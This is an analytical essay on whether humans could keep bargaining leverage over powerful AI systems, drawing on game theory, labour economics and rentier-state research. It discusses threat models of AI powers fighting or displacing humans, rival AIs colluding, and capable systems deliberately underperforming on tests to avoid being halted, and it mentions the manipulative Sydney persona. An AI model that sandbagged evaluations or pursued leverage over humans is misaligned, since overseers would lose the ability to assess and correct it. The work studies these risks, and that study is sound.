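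AI powers might judge one another better because they run on similar hardware, think at similar speeds, and could allow one another more detailed inspections than humans could follow. Some of Goldstein's reasons for misjudgment would still apply to them, including the lack of past wars and the incentive to bluff. Humans could often misjudge AI powers even if those powers rarely misjudge one another.

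Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems of roughly human-level power. He says models of strategic conflict no longer apply when the gap in power is extreme, as when people step on anthills, because the stronger side has almost nothing to lose. The example with a 2% chance is close to that limit. His analysis is therefore most relevant to a period when AI systems are strong enough to challenge governments but not yet strong enough to ignore them.

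He also asks whether a war would stay limited. He uses a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. A side that wages total war against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets 0. Restraint is the better choice only if a side thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show restraint too. Human armies have often built up that confidence around obvious dividing lines, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. These lines work best when both sides have something similar to protect.

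AI systems may have no cities or civilians, so Goldstein suggests creating symmetry with humans, for example by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster that humans would destroy in return. Rival AI powers would find symmetry more easily, because each would have data centres and power stations, which they could agree to spare in any war. That agreement would protect human cities only by accident, perhaps where a data centre stood inside one.

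### When power shifts fast

The commitment problem is a more serious threat to peace than misjudgement, because it can cause a war even between parties that know each other's strength perfectly. Suppose humans and an AI power divide 100 each year for two years. Humans have a 0.7 probability of winning a war this year, but only 0.02 next year. If they fight now, the winner gets everything in both years, and each side loses 20 from the fighting.

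If humans fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120. If they keep the peace, they can get at most all 100 this year and 3 next year, as in the earlier example. That totals 103, so they fight even if the AI power offers them everything it has today.

The AI power would be willing to promise humans more. If it gave them 100 this year and 40 next year, humans would have 140 and the AI power would have 60, whereas a war would give the AI power an expected 0.3 × 200 − 20 = 40. Both sides would be better off than in a war if the promise were kept. But next year the AI power could cut the 40 to 3 and humans couldn't stop it, so they have no reason to believe the promise.

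A slower change would leave room for a deal. If humans' chance of winning fell only from 70% to 50%, they could still expect terms worth about 50 next year. Together with 100 now, that is better than the 120 from war. Powell finds that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, can lead to preventive wars, surprise attacks that exploit the advantage of striking first, and wars over things that affect future strength.

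Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such shifts in power from AI. More data and computing power make systems more capable, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems may help improve their successors. Some of the obvious compromises would also shift power. Letting an AI system improve itself a little would make it slightly stronger in the next negotiation, while accepting an off-switch would make it weaker. He proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities, which would address the problem directly if humans could enforce the cap.

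In this situation humans have the stronger motive to attack early. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, meant to stop a rival before it became more dangerous. The rising side normally does better by waiting. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that the standard models of Fearon and Powell predict this, but point to Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak and rising states that went to war anyway. A rising AI power might also strike first if it expected humans to attack. If it waited, its peaceful conduct would be weak evidence of the terms it would demand later.

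Powell describes another reason for war, which doesn't require a shift in power. A single war that eliminates a threat ends the yearly spending needed to deter it. An AI power that spent 0.5 units of resources a year guarding against humans would recover the resources used in a 1-unit war within two years. An AI power that planned for centuries might find even a war that used a lot of resources worthwhile, unless disarming humans by agreement would use fewer.

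Rival AI powers could have the same problems with one another. If one discovered a much better way to train its successors, the others might attack before it could use the discovery. They could reduce this danger by inspecting one another and agreeing to grow at similar rates. That would preserve the balance among them while they all continued to outgrow humans.

Once the gap between AI powers and humans was wide and no longer changing quickly, Fearon's argument would again give some reason to expect peace, because humans would do better to accept almost any offer than to fight. That peace would not protect them from threats. The argument gives the least reason to expect peace in the earlier period, when human governments still have a good chance of winning a war but expect to lose that chance soon. They could also demand the most then, if they could find a way to make the AI powers keep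 their promises.

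## How much leverage humans need to keep a good bargain

In the bargaining examples so far, an AI power left humans a share of the resources only because it would have lost something by fighting them. An AI power that would win a war against humans may still need their technicians, power-station crews or chip factories, which gives it a second reason to leave them a share. Mohseni models both reasons together and asks how strong they must be in combination for humans to end up better off than they were before advanced AI existed.

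### What the model measures

Humans and an AI power divide one unit of resources, which stands for all land, energy and materials. The AI power's capability, κ (kappa), is the amount of whatever it wants that it can produce from one unit of resources.

An AI power's independence from humans, θ (theta), is the fraction of its productivity it would keep if humans stopped helping. At θ = 0 it could produce nothing without human help, and at θ = 1 it would lose nothing.

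In the model, γ (gamma) is the output humans could make the AI power lose through sabotage, shutdowns or war if bargaining failed. It is measured as a fraction of what the AI power could produce with all the resources and full human help.

Let x_h be the share of resources that would leave humans as well off as they were before AI. This share can be small, because AI may let people do more with what they have. Mohseni's working formula for human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the human share and s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans hold everything and s is 1, so the baseline is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI raises s to 5, humans reach the baseline when 5x = 1, so x_h is 0.2 and they could give up four-fifths of the world's resources without falling below it.

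Humans also need a certain share just to keep their workforce, institutions and infrastructure running. If they get less than this upkeep share, they can't help the AI power, and its productivity falls to the fraction θ.

### The most an AI power will give up

Suppose the AI power gives no weight to human welfare for its own sake. If it leaves humans a share x that covers their upkeep, it has 1 − x of the resources at full productivity and produces κ(1 − x). If bargaining fails, it has all the resources but works alone and suffers whatever damage humans can do, so it produces κ(θ − γ). It prefers the agreement if

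κ(1 − x) > κ(θ − γ).

Capability cancels out, and rearranging gives x < 1 − θ + γ. Humans need a share above x_h to be better off than before AI. A share that suits both sides therefore exists only if

1 − θ + γ > x_h.

The left-hand side measures human leverage. It adds the AI power's dependence on humans, 1 − θ, to the cost they can impose on it, γ. With x_h at 0.2, the condition gives these results:

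| Independence (θ) | Imposable cost (γ) | Upper limit on the human share | Can humans beat the baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.15 | No |
| 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | No |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |

In this model, greater capability does not by itself weaken humans. An AI power that becomes a thousand times more capable produces a thousand times more both with and without human help, so the trade-off stays the same. Greater capability weakens humans only if it also makes the AI power more independent, makes the damage humans can do less important, or improves the AI power's negotiating position.

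The "yes" rows also assume that the upkeep share is below the limit. Suppose θ is 0.7, γ is 0, and keeping the human workforce and its institutions going takes 0.35 of all resources. The AI power would have 0.65 left after upkeep but could produce 0.7 alone, so it would do without humans even though 0.2 would have satisfied them. At θ = 1, the upkeep share no longer matters because the AI power has no use for human help. Humans then need γ to be above 0.2.

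Even when the condition holds, humans may not get a good deal. An AI power with a strong enough bargaining position, perhaps because it is more patient or can commit first, will offer only the upkeep share or slightly more than humans would have without an agreement, whichever is higher. With an upkeep share of 0.05, human welfare would be about 0.22, roughly a third of the baseline. Humans would accept this if they would lose more than about two-thirds of their former welfare in a breakdown. They could end up with this deal even if the AI power could produce nothing without them.

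To check how much this matters, Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameter values, with γ at zero. A share that would benefit both sides existed in 62% of the combinations, but humans got such a share from an AI power that did not care about them in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges he sampled and are not forecasts.

### Why threats lose their force

Once an AI power no longer needs human help, humans' only leverage is the damage they can do. γ measures that damage as a share of the AI power's output, so it shrinks as output grows unless humans become able to do more damage. Suppose the AI power could produce 100 units of output and humans could destroy 30 of them. Then γ is 0.3, which is above the 0.2 humans need. If the AI power becomes ten times as productive and humans can still destroy only 30 units, γ falls to 0.03, well below what they need.

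A fully independent AI power will leave humans the resources they need only if humans can destroy more output, in absolute terms, than it could produce with those resources. At first, the resources are worth 20 units of output to it, and a threat to destroy 30 units protects humans. After the tenfold improvement, the same resources are worth 200 units, so humans must be able to destroy more than 200.

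This suggests that the kind of growth matters. If the AI power grew tenfold by building solar farms in space, without becoming more productive per unit of resources, the resources humans need would still be worth 20 to it and the threat of 30 would still be enough. Both γ and the share humans need would fall to a tenth. Humans lose protection when an AI power finds better uses for the land they live on, but not simply because it gets richer elsewhere.

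Some threats can also do more damage as their target grows. If humans could cut the electricity to half of all data centres, they could halve the AI power's output however large it became. This control would serve them better than a fixed stock of weapons. But an AI power that gets nothing else from humans would be better off without them, so it would have good reason to build its own electricity supply.

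An attacker could also face losses from a rival AI power that would exploit its war on humans, as in the earlier example. If the rival grows as fast as the attacker, those losses need not shrink relative to the attacker's output. Mohseni does not model this case, but this threat may be the best protection that a balance of power offers to humans who have nothing to sell, as long as the rivals do not collude.

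### Rival buyers and rival sellers

Several AI powers might also compete for human help. In Mohseni's version, humans can work with only one of them. The winner reaches full productivity, and the losers produce only a fraction θ of that. Each AI power therefore raises its offer x until winning is no better than losing, at 1 − x = θ. Humans then receive 1 − θ, the full value of their help, as long as this covers their upkeep.

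Competition between bidders can raise the human share to 0.3 when θ = 0.7, but to no more than 0.05 when θ = 0.95. Adding bidders doesn't raise that limit, because it doesn't make human help more useful.

If only output counts, even AI powers that fear one another won't offer more than this to keep human help away from a rival. An AI power that gave 0.10 for human help when θ is 0.95 would be left with 0.90, while the rivals it had outbid would each have 0.95. This could change if a small contribution would decide a contest, as it did for the humans with a strength of 1.5 who determined which coalition had a majority. Their help could then be worth far more than the output it adds.

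Competition among humans worsens the terms they can get. Suppose an AI power needs skilled crews to maintain its chip factories, and two countries have equally good ones. Without a deal, each country would keep 60% of its pre-AI welfare. If one asks for terms that would restore it to 90%, the other can ask for 85% and win the contract. They keep undercutting each other until both ask for barely more than 60%. Mohseni proves that this happens with two or more identical suppliers, however much the AI power depends on what they sell.

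Yudkowsky makes the same point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* with a joke about selling the billionaire Bernard Arnault a cookie for $77. Even if Arnault values the cookie at more than $77, he will pay that much only if he can't buy one for less elsewhere.

So a country has leverage if it controls a chokepoint, something the AI power needs and cannot get from anyone else. The two countries could create one by agreeing to sell their crews' work jointly, but each would then be tempted to offer a secret discount. Computer chips and data centres are more obvious chokepoints, and some proposals for governing AI rely on controlling them.

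Such control might protect only the people who have it. In Mohseni's example, 5% of humans control what the AI power depends on. They stay above their baseline without the AI power's goodwill until θ passes 0.92, while the other 95% already need that goodwill at θ = 0.5. The gap arises because the example assumes that the majority bargains less effectively and has more to lose if bargaining fails. If the majority matched the minority in both respects, it would need no goodwill at θ = 0.5. Still, the example shows how humans could keep plenty of leverage as a species while most of them had very little, which would be a case of power concentration.

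### How bad it is to fall below the baseline

In the model, any outcome below the pre-AI baseline is a failure, but many such outcomes are far from extinction. At θ = 0.85 with no threat available, the AI power could leave humans up to 0.15 of the resources. Their welfare would then be about 0.53, or 83% of the baseline. People would be poorer, but most could presumably survive.

If humans have no leverage, their fate depends on how much they lose when bargaining fails. Mohseni treats this loss as a separate quantity that the model's user supplies. The loss could be set at 30% of their former welfare or at all of it. The model doesn't show which is more realistic, so it gives much more support to a claim about humans losing a good bargain than to one about their survival.

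An AI power that wanted nothing humans have would take nothing from them if bargaining failed. Mohseni accepts that humans would then need no leverage to stay at the baseline, but he replies that AI powers with open-ended goals would want the resources humans use and could outbid people for them.

Yudkowsky argues that even a very small human share would not be safe. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so AIs that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose almost none of the light. He thinks AIs with no interest in humans would still close the gap, because they would do slightly better with the extra light.

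That argument works if the AI power risks nothing by closing the gap. If closing it risked even a small loss, such as a dispute with a rival that wanted Earth left alone, the AI power would do better to leave it open. When the human share is very small, the AI power has little to gain by taking it, so a very small γ is enough to protect that share. This is more reassuring about the distant future than about the first decades, when AI industry would still be on Earth and would compete with people for power stations and land.

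The pessimistic conclusion also depends on the assumption that independence rises with capability. Mohseni says that he has assumed this, not shown it, and that new tasks for humans might keep appearing. Even if independence does rise, human needs may fall too. If AI made resources fifty times as productive in human hands, x_h would be 0.02 and a good bargain would be possible until θ reached 0.98. But people will always need some land, food and energy, and no productivity gain helps once θ is 1 and γ is 0, because every unit left to humans is then a loss to an AI power that doesn't care about them.

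Humans might not notice their leverage running out. If they would halt any AI system they knew to be highly capable, a capable system has a reason to do badly on tests, whether or not its goals are friendly. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much AI systems still depend on people for labour, chips and power, as well as how capable the systems are. Such tracking would be useful even if the rest of the model were wrong.

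### Comparative advantage

Many economists would object that humans can stay useful without being better than AI at anything. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others do by spending time on it. In his 2024 essay *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (reposted with clarifications in 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith uses this idea to argue that most people might keep well-paid work even if AI surpassed them at every task.

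In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing power can do either $1,000 worth of medical work or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering in an hour, while a human doctor can do $200 worth of medical work. Using the computing power for medicine would give up $1,000, so it makes sense to leave the medical work to the doctor, who has no better use for her hour. Smith adds that more computing power would not change this, because a richer economy would find more valuable uses for AI, and using it on some tasks would still be wasteful.

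The argument depends on AI facing some limit that humans do not, such as a limited supply of chips. If it does, humans can add something to an AI power's output, which means that θ is below 1. Mohseni points out that a good bargain also requires what humans add to be worth more than the share they need.

In a textbook-style example from Yudkowsky's essay, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and the less productive Sylvania needs 50. If they specialise and trade, Freedonia needs 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Both gain, but Freedonia saves only one hour, or about 4%. If it could save two hours by taking Sylvania's land, the gains from trade would give it no selfish reason to leave Sylvania alone.

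Comparative advantage also doesn't determine how much anyone earns. *On comparative advantage and AGI* stresses that the principle only identifies who should do which task to maximise total output. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers have fallen by 40% worldwide since 1890 and by 90% in Europe, according to figures cited in the essay.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explains how pay could fall even as the economy grew. He uses a standard formula in which output depends on technology, labour, capital and land:

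Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c, with a + b + c = 1.

Here A is the level of technology, and L, K and W are the amounts of labour, capital and land. AI workers add to L and can help build more K, but the amount of land is fixed. In a competitive market, the wage is the extra output from one more unit of labour. If land's exponent, c, is 0.2 and labour and capital both grow a hundredfold, the wage is multiplied by 100^(−0.2), or about 0.4. A would have to rise to about 2.5 times its original level to keep wages where they were.

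Barnett thinks technology might well improve fast enough to do this for many years, but that it will eventually approach physical limits. His personal guess is a one-in-three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within a century. These estimates cover only wages, and people could still live on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

Smith describes a similar exception to his own argument. Humans don't need chips, but they and AI both need energy. The human doctor has to earn enough to buy the energy and land that keep her fed and housed. If an AI company could make more money with those resources than she can, it will outbid her. In that case, he writes, "it could make economic sense to starve human beings" in order to run more AI. Similarly, he thinks horses declined because people found better uses for city land and for the time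 they had spent looking after horses, even though hay became cheaper.

He doubts that this will happen to humans. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be limiting the supply of computing power. He also expects governments to step in before people starve, and the 2026 version calls for laws to stop data centres from using too much energy and land. This reply is sensible if human governments are still in charge, but in a world of AI powers they could impose such limits only if they still had leverage over those powers.

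### The parable of the bees

Perhaps a weak partner doesn't need to bargain at all. Suppose bees in 10,000 BC had foreseen how powerful humans would become and concluded that humans would wipe them out. They would have missed that humans would want their crops pollinated. Optimists infer that AI powers might likewise protect humans because humans turn out to be useful in some way that is hard to replace.

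Managed honey bees have become more numerous without military power, a vote or any ability to negotiate. Phiri, Fèvre and Hidano (2022), in *Uptrend in global managed honey bee colonies and production*, found that the number of managed colonies increased by 85% worldwide between 1961 and 2017.

*Mounting evidence that managed and introduced bees have negative impacts* (Iwasaki and Hogendoorn, 2022) reports that many wild bee species are declining while managed bees become more common. The main cause is probably habitat loss to farms and cities, but in about two-thirds of the studies reviewed, managed and introduced bees also appeared to cause harm, for instance by competing for food or spreading disease. Human demand for pollination has protected the bees that beekeepers keep, but it may have harmed others. AI powers might similarly look after the humans they employ while taking land from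 other humans.

People try to replace even useful bees. Almond growers in California traditionally relied on rented hives, and the average rent per hive rose from about $70 in 1995 to about $180 in 2018. Breeders responded with a variety called Independence, which sellers advertised as not needing bees. Sáez, Aizen and colleagues (2020), in *Bees increase crop yield in an alleged pollinator-independent almond variety*, tested this on 30 trees, covering ten with fine mesh during flowering to keep bees out. The covered trees produced 4.5 kg of almonds each, compared with 5.5 kg for trees open to bees.

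In the bargaining model, the new variety gave growers a θ of about 0.8. Sáez and colleagues estimate that growers who rented hives would still make about 10% more profit than growers who didn't. This is mildly encouraging, because the variety was designed to make bees unnecessary and did not quite succeed. But older varieties had depended almost entirely on bees, so a single new variety removed most of the bees' leverage.

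The rent also goes to beekeepers, while the bees receive only their upkeep. Humans who negotiated for themselves could hope for more. But growers wanted a self-pollinating tree partly because hives were expensive, and a high price for human help would give AI powers the same reason to find a way to do without it.

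## How humans lose economic and political leverage

Kulveit and colleagues think humans could lose leverage as companies, governments and media businesses each find that a machine does some job better or more cheaply than a person. This could happen without coordination or ill will, just as almond growers did not need to coordinate or wish bees harm for a self-pollinating tree to make hives less valuable.

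Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why institutions serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, so they have had to keep most people alive, fairly healthy and more or less willing to take part. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than deliberate steering and is easy to overlook, because nobody has ever seen an economy without workers. Even the most brutal regimes in history needed people, which gave those people some influence, and the regimes eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs.

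If machines take over these roles, the dependence ends. People also find it harder to exert deliberate influence, since a strike does little damage to an employer with a good substitute for its workers, and neither does a boycott by customers who have no money to spend.

### Workers, customers and competition

For over a century, about 60% of US output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Kulveit and colleagues use these figures to describe an economy in which people mostly produce things for other people. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because her own useful work earns her the money to pay for it. If AI does the work, money no longer flows mainly to workers. Companies then have less reason to produce what workers want, unless those workers own capital or a government supports them.

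Employers might replace people even if they would prefer to keep them. Suppose two insurers use the same AI system to price policies. One uses its prices immediately, while the other has an employee check each price, which takes a day and adds $40 to the cost. If the mistakes the employee catches would have cost less than $40 per policy, the second insurer has to charge more and will lose customers.

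Kulveit and colleagues list several reasons why such gaps could widen. AI systems don't tire, and a company can copy one for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers of people must also follow rules on wages and safety, few of which apply to AI. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) adds that governments generally tax labour more heavily than capital and treat AI models as capital even when they do an employee's work. Part of AI's advantage therefore comes from the law, and legislators could remove that part.

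A government could also require every insurer to check its decisions, so that no domestic company loses by being careful. But governments compete too, and a state that relies on people for defence, economic planning or regulation may fall behind one that hands these tasks to AI. MacInnes and colleagues (2024), whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, write that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people." If some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to keep their citizens in charge, the most powerful economies may be those where citizens have the least influence.

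Competitive pressure is often weaker than this. Monopolies and public services can stay inefficient for decades, and some customers will pay extra to deal with a person. A company can probably survive a 5% cost disadvantage more easily than a tenfold one, so much depends on how large AI's cost advantage becomes.

The pressure on AI powers to exclude humans would depend on how they maintain the balance of power among themselves. If each stays safe only by growing as fast as its rivals, none can safely rely on slow human partners. If they inspect one another and agree to limit growth, they could safely involve humans, although they would still need a reason to want to.

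Competition can also discourage employers from training people. Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, model a company whose experienced staff earn it 30 units per period with AI. Junior staff cost 3 units per period, plus 2 for each attempt to hire, and add nothing while the experienced staff are there. But experienced staff have a 7% chance of leaving each period, and the company can replace them only with juniors it has trained.

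In this model, the best long-run policy is to hire juniors and have them work without AI, because they then learn slightly faster. But the model includes no competitors. A rival that skipped the training would have 30 units per period to spend instead of 27 until its own staff left, and it might use that time to drive the company that trains juniors out of business.

### Wages and the price of computing

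Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows in this economy, wages approach what the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work could earn in other uses.

Suppose an accountant earns $50 an hour, and the computing power that could do her work would earn $8 an hour in its best other use. Employers could rent it for about $8, so competition would pull her wage down towards that level. Her wage would not fall much below $8, because at $7 employers would do better to hire her and use the computing power for something else. Restrepo's result therefore doesn't imply that wages fall to zero. If the computing power were valuable enough in other uses, it could even cost more than today's wages.

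Restrepo finds that long-run output is the sum of what computing power and people contribute, so labour's share of total income falls towards zero as computing power grows. If all human labour is worth 10 units of computing power and the economy has 10 units of computing power, people produce half of total output. With 990 units, people produce 1%, even though they produce as much as before.

People might still have jobs. Restrepo distinguishes between "bottleneck" work, without which growth would slow, and "supplementary" work, which growth does not depend on. The economy eventually automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to humans. Fortune (2026) quotes his remark that much of today's work "may never be automated", because computing power will have more important uses.

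This is good news for people who want jobs, but it adds little to their leverage. If hairdressing is supplementary work, a strike by every hairdresser in the world would inconvenience customers without slowing growth. In terms of Mohseni's bargaining model, an AI power could be almost completely independent of humans even if most humans had jobs.

Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can replace any worker, and that the supply of it keeps expanding. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) questions how soon this would apply to physical work, because tasks people find easy, such as walking around and handling objects, can need enormous amounts of computation. If some of these tasks are bottlenecks, humans could keep doing them for a long time and keep a positive share of income. They would then have leverage, because the economy could not grow freely without them. But this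 leverage would last indefinitely only if the supply of computing power stopped growing or no amount of it could do the tasks.

Wages may also be a poor warning sign. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate an economy in which AI gradually takes over human tasks. In their fastest scenario, growth is ten times what it would be under business as usual, but wages collapse as the economy approaches full automation. Wages may recover if enough capital accumulates to make labour scarce again, but a fixed supply of a resource such as minerals makes the outlook worse. Kulveit and colleagues draw on these simulations to describe a path where wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete, so workers would be earning more than ever shortly before they lost most of their leverage.

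Korinek and Suh also find that slowing automation could benefit workers considerably, but the economy would give up a growing fraction of its output. A country with powerful rivals might be unwilling to accept that loss.

### What labour data show so far

The evidence from current labour markets is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young ...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. It updates a 2025 study that used payroll records to compare workers of different ages in the same companies, which helps to rule out the possibility that the gap arose because some companies were doing badly. Irwin, Wu and Barez describe an earlier result from the project as a 16% rise in unemployment, but the project measured employment, and young people who don't find one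 kind of job may find another.

AI may not be the only cause of the gap. The US central bank began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back. Comparing workers within the same company does not rule out this explanation if companies that need to save money stop hiring beginners before they stop hiring experienced workers.

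*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel et al., 2025) compares how quickly the mix of occupations in the US has changed since ChatGPT's release with how quickly it changed when computers and the internet arrived. It finds no clear disruption across the economy as a whole, and some of the recent change began before ChatGPT. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) links survey answers from 25,000 workers in Denmark, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, to official records. It finds no significant effect on earnings or hours, and rules out average effects larger than about 1%.

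The Danish surveys are only weak evidence about what comes next, because they date from 2023 and 2024, when chatbots needed much more supervision than the AI agents of 2026. The finding about young workers is more worrying for the future than its size suggests, because people need early jobs to become experienced workers. None of these studies measures leverage directly. A better test would be whether employers could keep operating if their staff stopped working, which employment figures cannot show.

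### Two economies side by side

If AI powers eventually need nothing from people, they might trade only with one another. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which this happens. A fixed amount of money circulates among participants, who may be people, AI systems or whole countries. Each participant decides how to divide its money among its own products and those of each other participant. It wants to get as much as possible per period in the long run, so it has to consider whether the money it spends will come back.

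With two participants, A and B, suppose that A spends a fraction p of its money with B, and B spends a fraction q of its money with A. In the long run, A holds q/(p + q) of all the money. If each unit of money buys A a benefit of a from its own products and b from B's, its benefit per period is

q/(p + q) × [pb + (1 − p)a].

Suppose a is 10, b is 15, and B spends everything with A, so q is 1. If A also spends everything with B, it holds half the money and gets 7.5. If it buys only its own products, it eventually holds all the money and gets 10. So A refuses to buy from B, even though B's products are 50% better. Cai and colleagues prove that the two trade only if each at least doubles its benefit per unit of money by buying from the other.

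They then consider two powerful AI systems and two humans, and assume that either AI system offers any buyer more for its money than either human does. The AI systems never buy from the humans, because each would do better to buy its own products and keep the money. The humans can see that money they spend on AI products will never come back to them, so they stop buying from the AI systems. Each pair trades only within itself, and the AI systems contribute nothing to human welfare.

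This conclusion depends on fixed prices. In a real market, people who ran short of money would charge less for their services, and at some price an AI power might find some worth buying. Comparative advantage works this way in Noah Smith's example of the doctor. Cai and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that AI products are always the better buy. They therefore show what follows if humans have nothing worth selling, but not that humans would ever be in that position.

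In their follow-up, Yang and colleagues let participants care more about the present than the future. A single unit of money passes between two humans and an AI system. The first human gets a benefit of 100 from buying the AI system's services, or 5 from buying the second human's. The second human gets 80 from the AI system's services, or 100 from the first human's. The AI system gets 1,000 from its own services and 30 from either human's, so it never spends the money on a human's services.

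If the first human buys from the AI system, she gets a benefit of 100 once. If she buys from the other human, the money returns to her two periods later, so she gets 5 every second period. If a benefit in the next period is worth γ times the same benefit now, buying from the human is worth 5/(1 − γ²) in total. This is more than 100 only if γ is above about 0.975, which means a discount rate below about 2.6% a year if each period is a year. The second human does not face this tradeoff, because he prefers the first human's services.

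Humans could keep a separate economy by trading with one another only if they were very patient or something stopped them from buying AI products. If two people depend on trade with each other and one starts buying from AIs instead, both lose all their future income, including the one who kept buying from humans. With billions of people, someone would always be tempted, perhaps by a medicine that only an AI power can make. Tariffs or bans could help, but they would require a human government strong enough to enforce them against its own citizens.

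A separate economy would also need land, energy and raw materials, which neither model includes. A human government can print money, but AI powers would have little use for it unless they could buy something with it, so people would probably trade land, minerals or electricity for AI products. Each trade would leave the human economy with fewer of the resources it needs, and AI powers could outbid people for much of what remained if the owners were free to sell.

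People would also need to keep their skills. In another of Yang and colleagues' models, a low-skilled worker gets 15 by giving a training task to AI and 10 by doing it herself. She is often better off doing it herself, because this gives her a 30% chance of becoming highly skilled, and a highly skilled worker gets 100 for solving new kinds of problem that AI cannot solve. If AI could solve those problems as well, she would lose this reason to learn. But a society that wanted to be able to live without AI would still need people who could run its farms and hospitals.

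If humans could meet all these conditions, they would have a good fallback. People lived without advanced AI before, so a working human economy would put their disagreement point close to the pre-AI baseline. But they would still have no influence over the AI powers, which would have no reason to consult them.

### Governments that can do without their citizens

Governments have also needed people, and Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly's argument that this need helped make them more responsive. A state that wanted productive workers had reason to build schools, and one that wanted a motivated army had reason to extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues note that South Korea and Taiwan became democracies after authoritarian governments had invested in education and the rule of law for about two generations.

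Soldiers and police also act as a check on governments. A government that mistreats the population it recruits them from risks a coup, or may find that nobody defends it against one. Individual officers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with AI-controlled weapons and surveillance would have less reason to fear coups or refusals, and it might be able to stop protests before they began. Officials and judges provide a similar check through their discretion in applying the law. If AI systems drafted and interpreted laws, the laws could become too complicated for citizens to challenge without relying on AI themselves.

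Political scientists have studied a partial version of this situation in "rentier states", which get much of their income from oil or other resources and so rely less on taxing their citizens. The theory is that people who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in government, and that rulers can use the resource income to keep the army and the elite loyal. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this theory to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that once governments and companies earn their money from AI, they will lose their reason to invest in people, much as some oil-rich governments neglect their citizens. They expect companies to automate junior jobs first and then more senior ones.

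The evidence on oil and democracy is disputed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to test whether dependence on oil exports predicted a country's democracy score five years later, after allowing for its income, its earlier score and several other differences. Greater dependence on oil predicted less democracy, and not only in the Middle East. He found tentative support for three explanations: low taxes and generous spending reduced the pressure for democracy, oil paid for stronger security forces, and oil wealth did little to move people into the kinds of work that help them organise.

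Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that comparisons between countries may miss other ways in which those that depend on oil differ from the rest. Weak institutions, for example, might keep a country undemocratic and also prevent it from developing other industries, leaving it dependent on oil. They followed 168 countries over time, using data going back as far as 1800. Countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on resources, and many of the tests suggested the opposite.

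Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed these data and found that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s. Around that time, many governments took control of oil production from foreign companies and began to collect most of the profits. If this shift explains the finding, the political effect of AI income may depend heavily on who receives it.

The analogy with oil states probably understates the danger in one respect, because even the richest oil state needs human soldiers and police. But it may overstate how badly people would live. Irwin, Wu and Barez write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is clearly wrong for Saudi Arabia. The Saudi government has provided its citizens with jobs and extensive public services while giving them little say in how it rules. Oil income there has harmed citizens' political influence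 more than their living standards, and AI income might have a similar effect.

Irwin, Wu and Barez recommend "token taxes", which are charges on the use of AI models, partly as a defence against gradual disempowerment. Such a tax could replace the revenue that governments lose when people stop working. But a government funded by it would depend on AI companies instead of on its citizens' work, which is the danger described in rentier-state theory. The tax might protect citizens better if the law sent the money directly to them and officials could not redirect it.

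All these cases involve human rulers, who have relatives and still need some people, such as doctors. AI powers would need human taxes and soldiers even less. If oil income does weaken democracy, that supports the idea that rulers listen less to people they do not need, but does not show what happens when rulers need nobody.

### Audiences and values

Kulveit and colleagues think of culture as a competition among ideas, customs and works of art, which spread if people adopt them and pass them on. Harmful ideas can spread too, but a belief that ruins the communities that hold it eventually loses its believers. This limit would weaken if AI systems could create, select and spread ideas among themselves.

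The main example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text became training data for later models. People could then get unrelated models to behave like Sydney with a few lines of instruction. The harm was small, and it was mostly people who spread the behaviour, so the example shows only that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one AI system to others through human culture.

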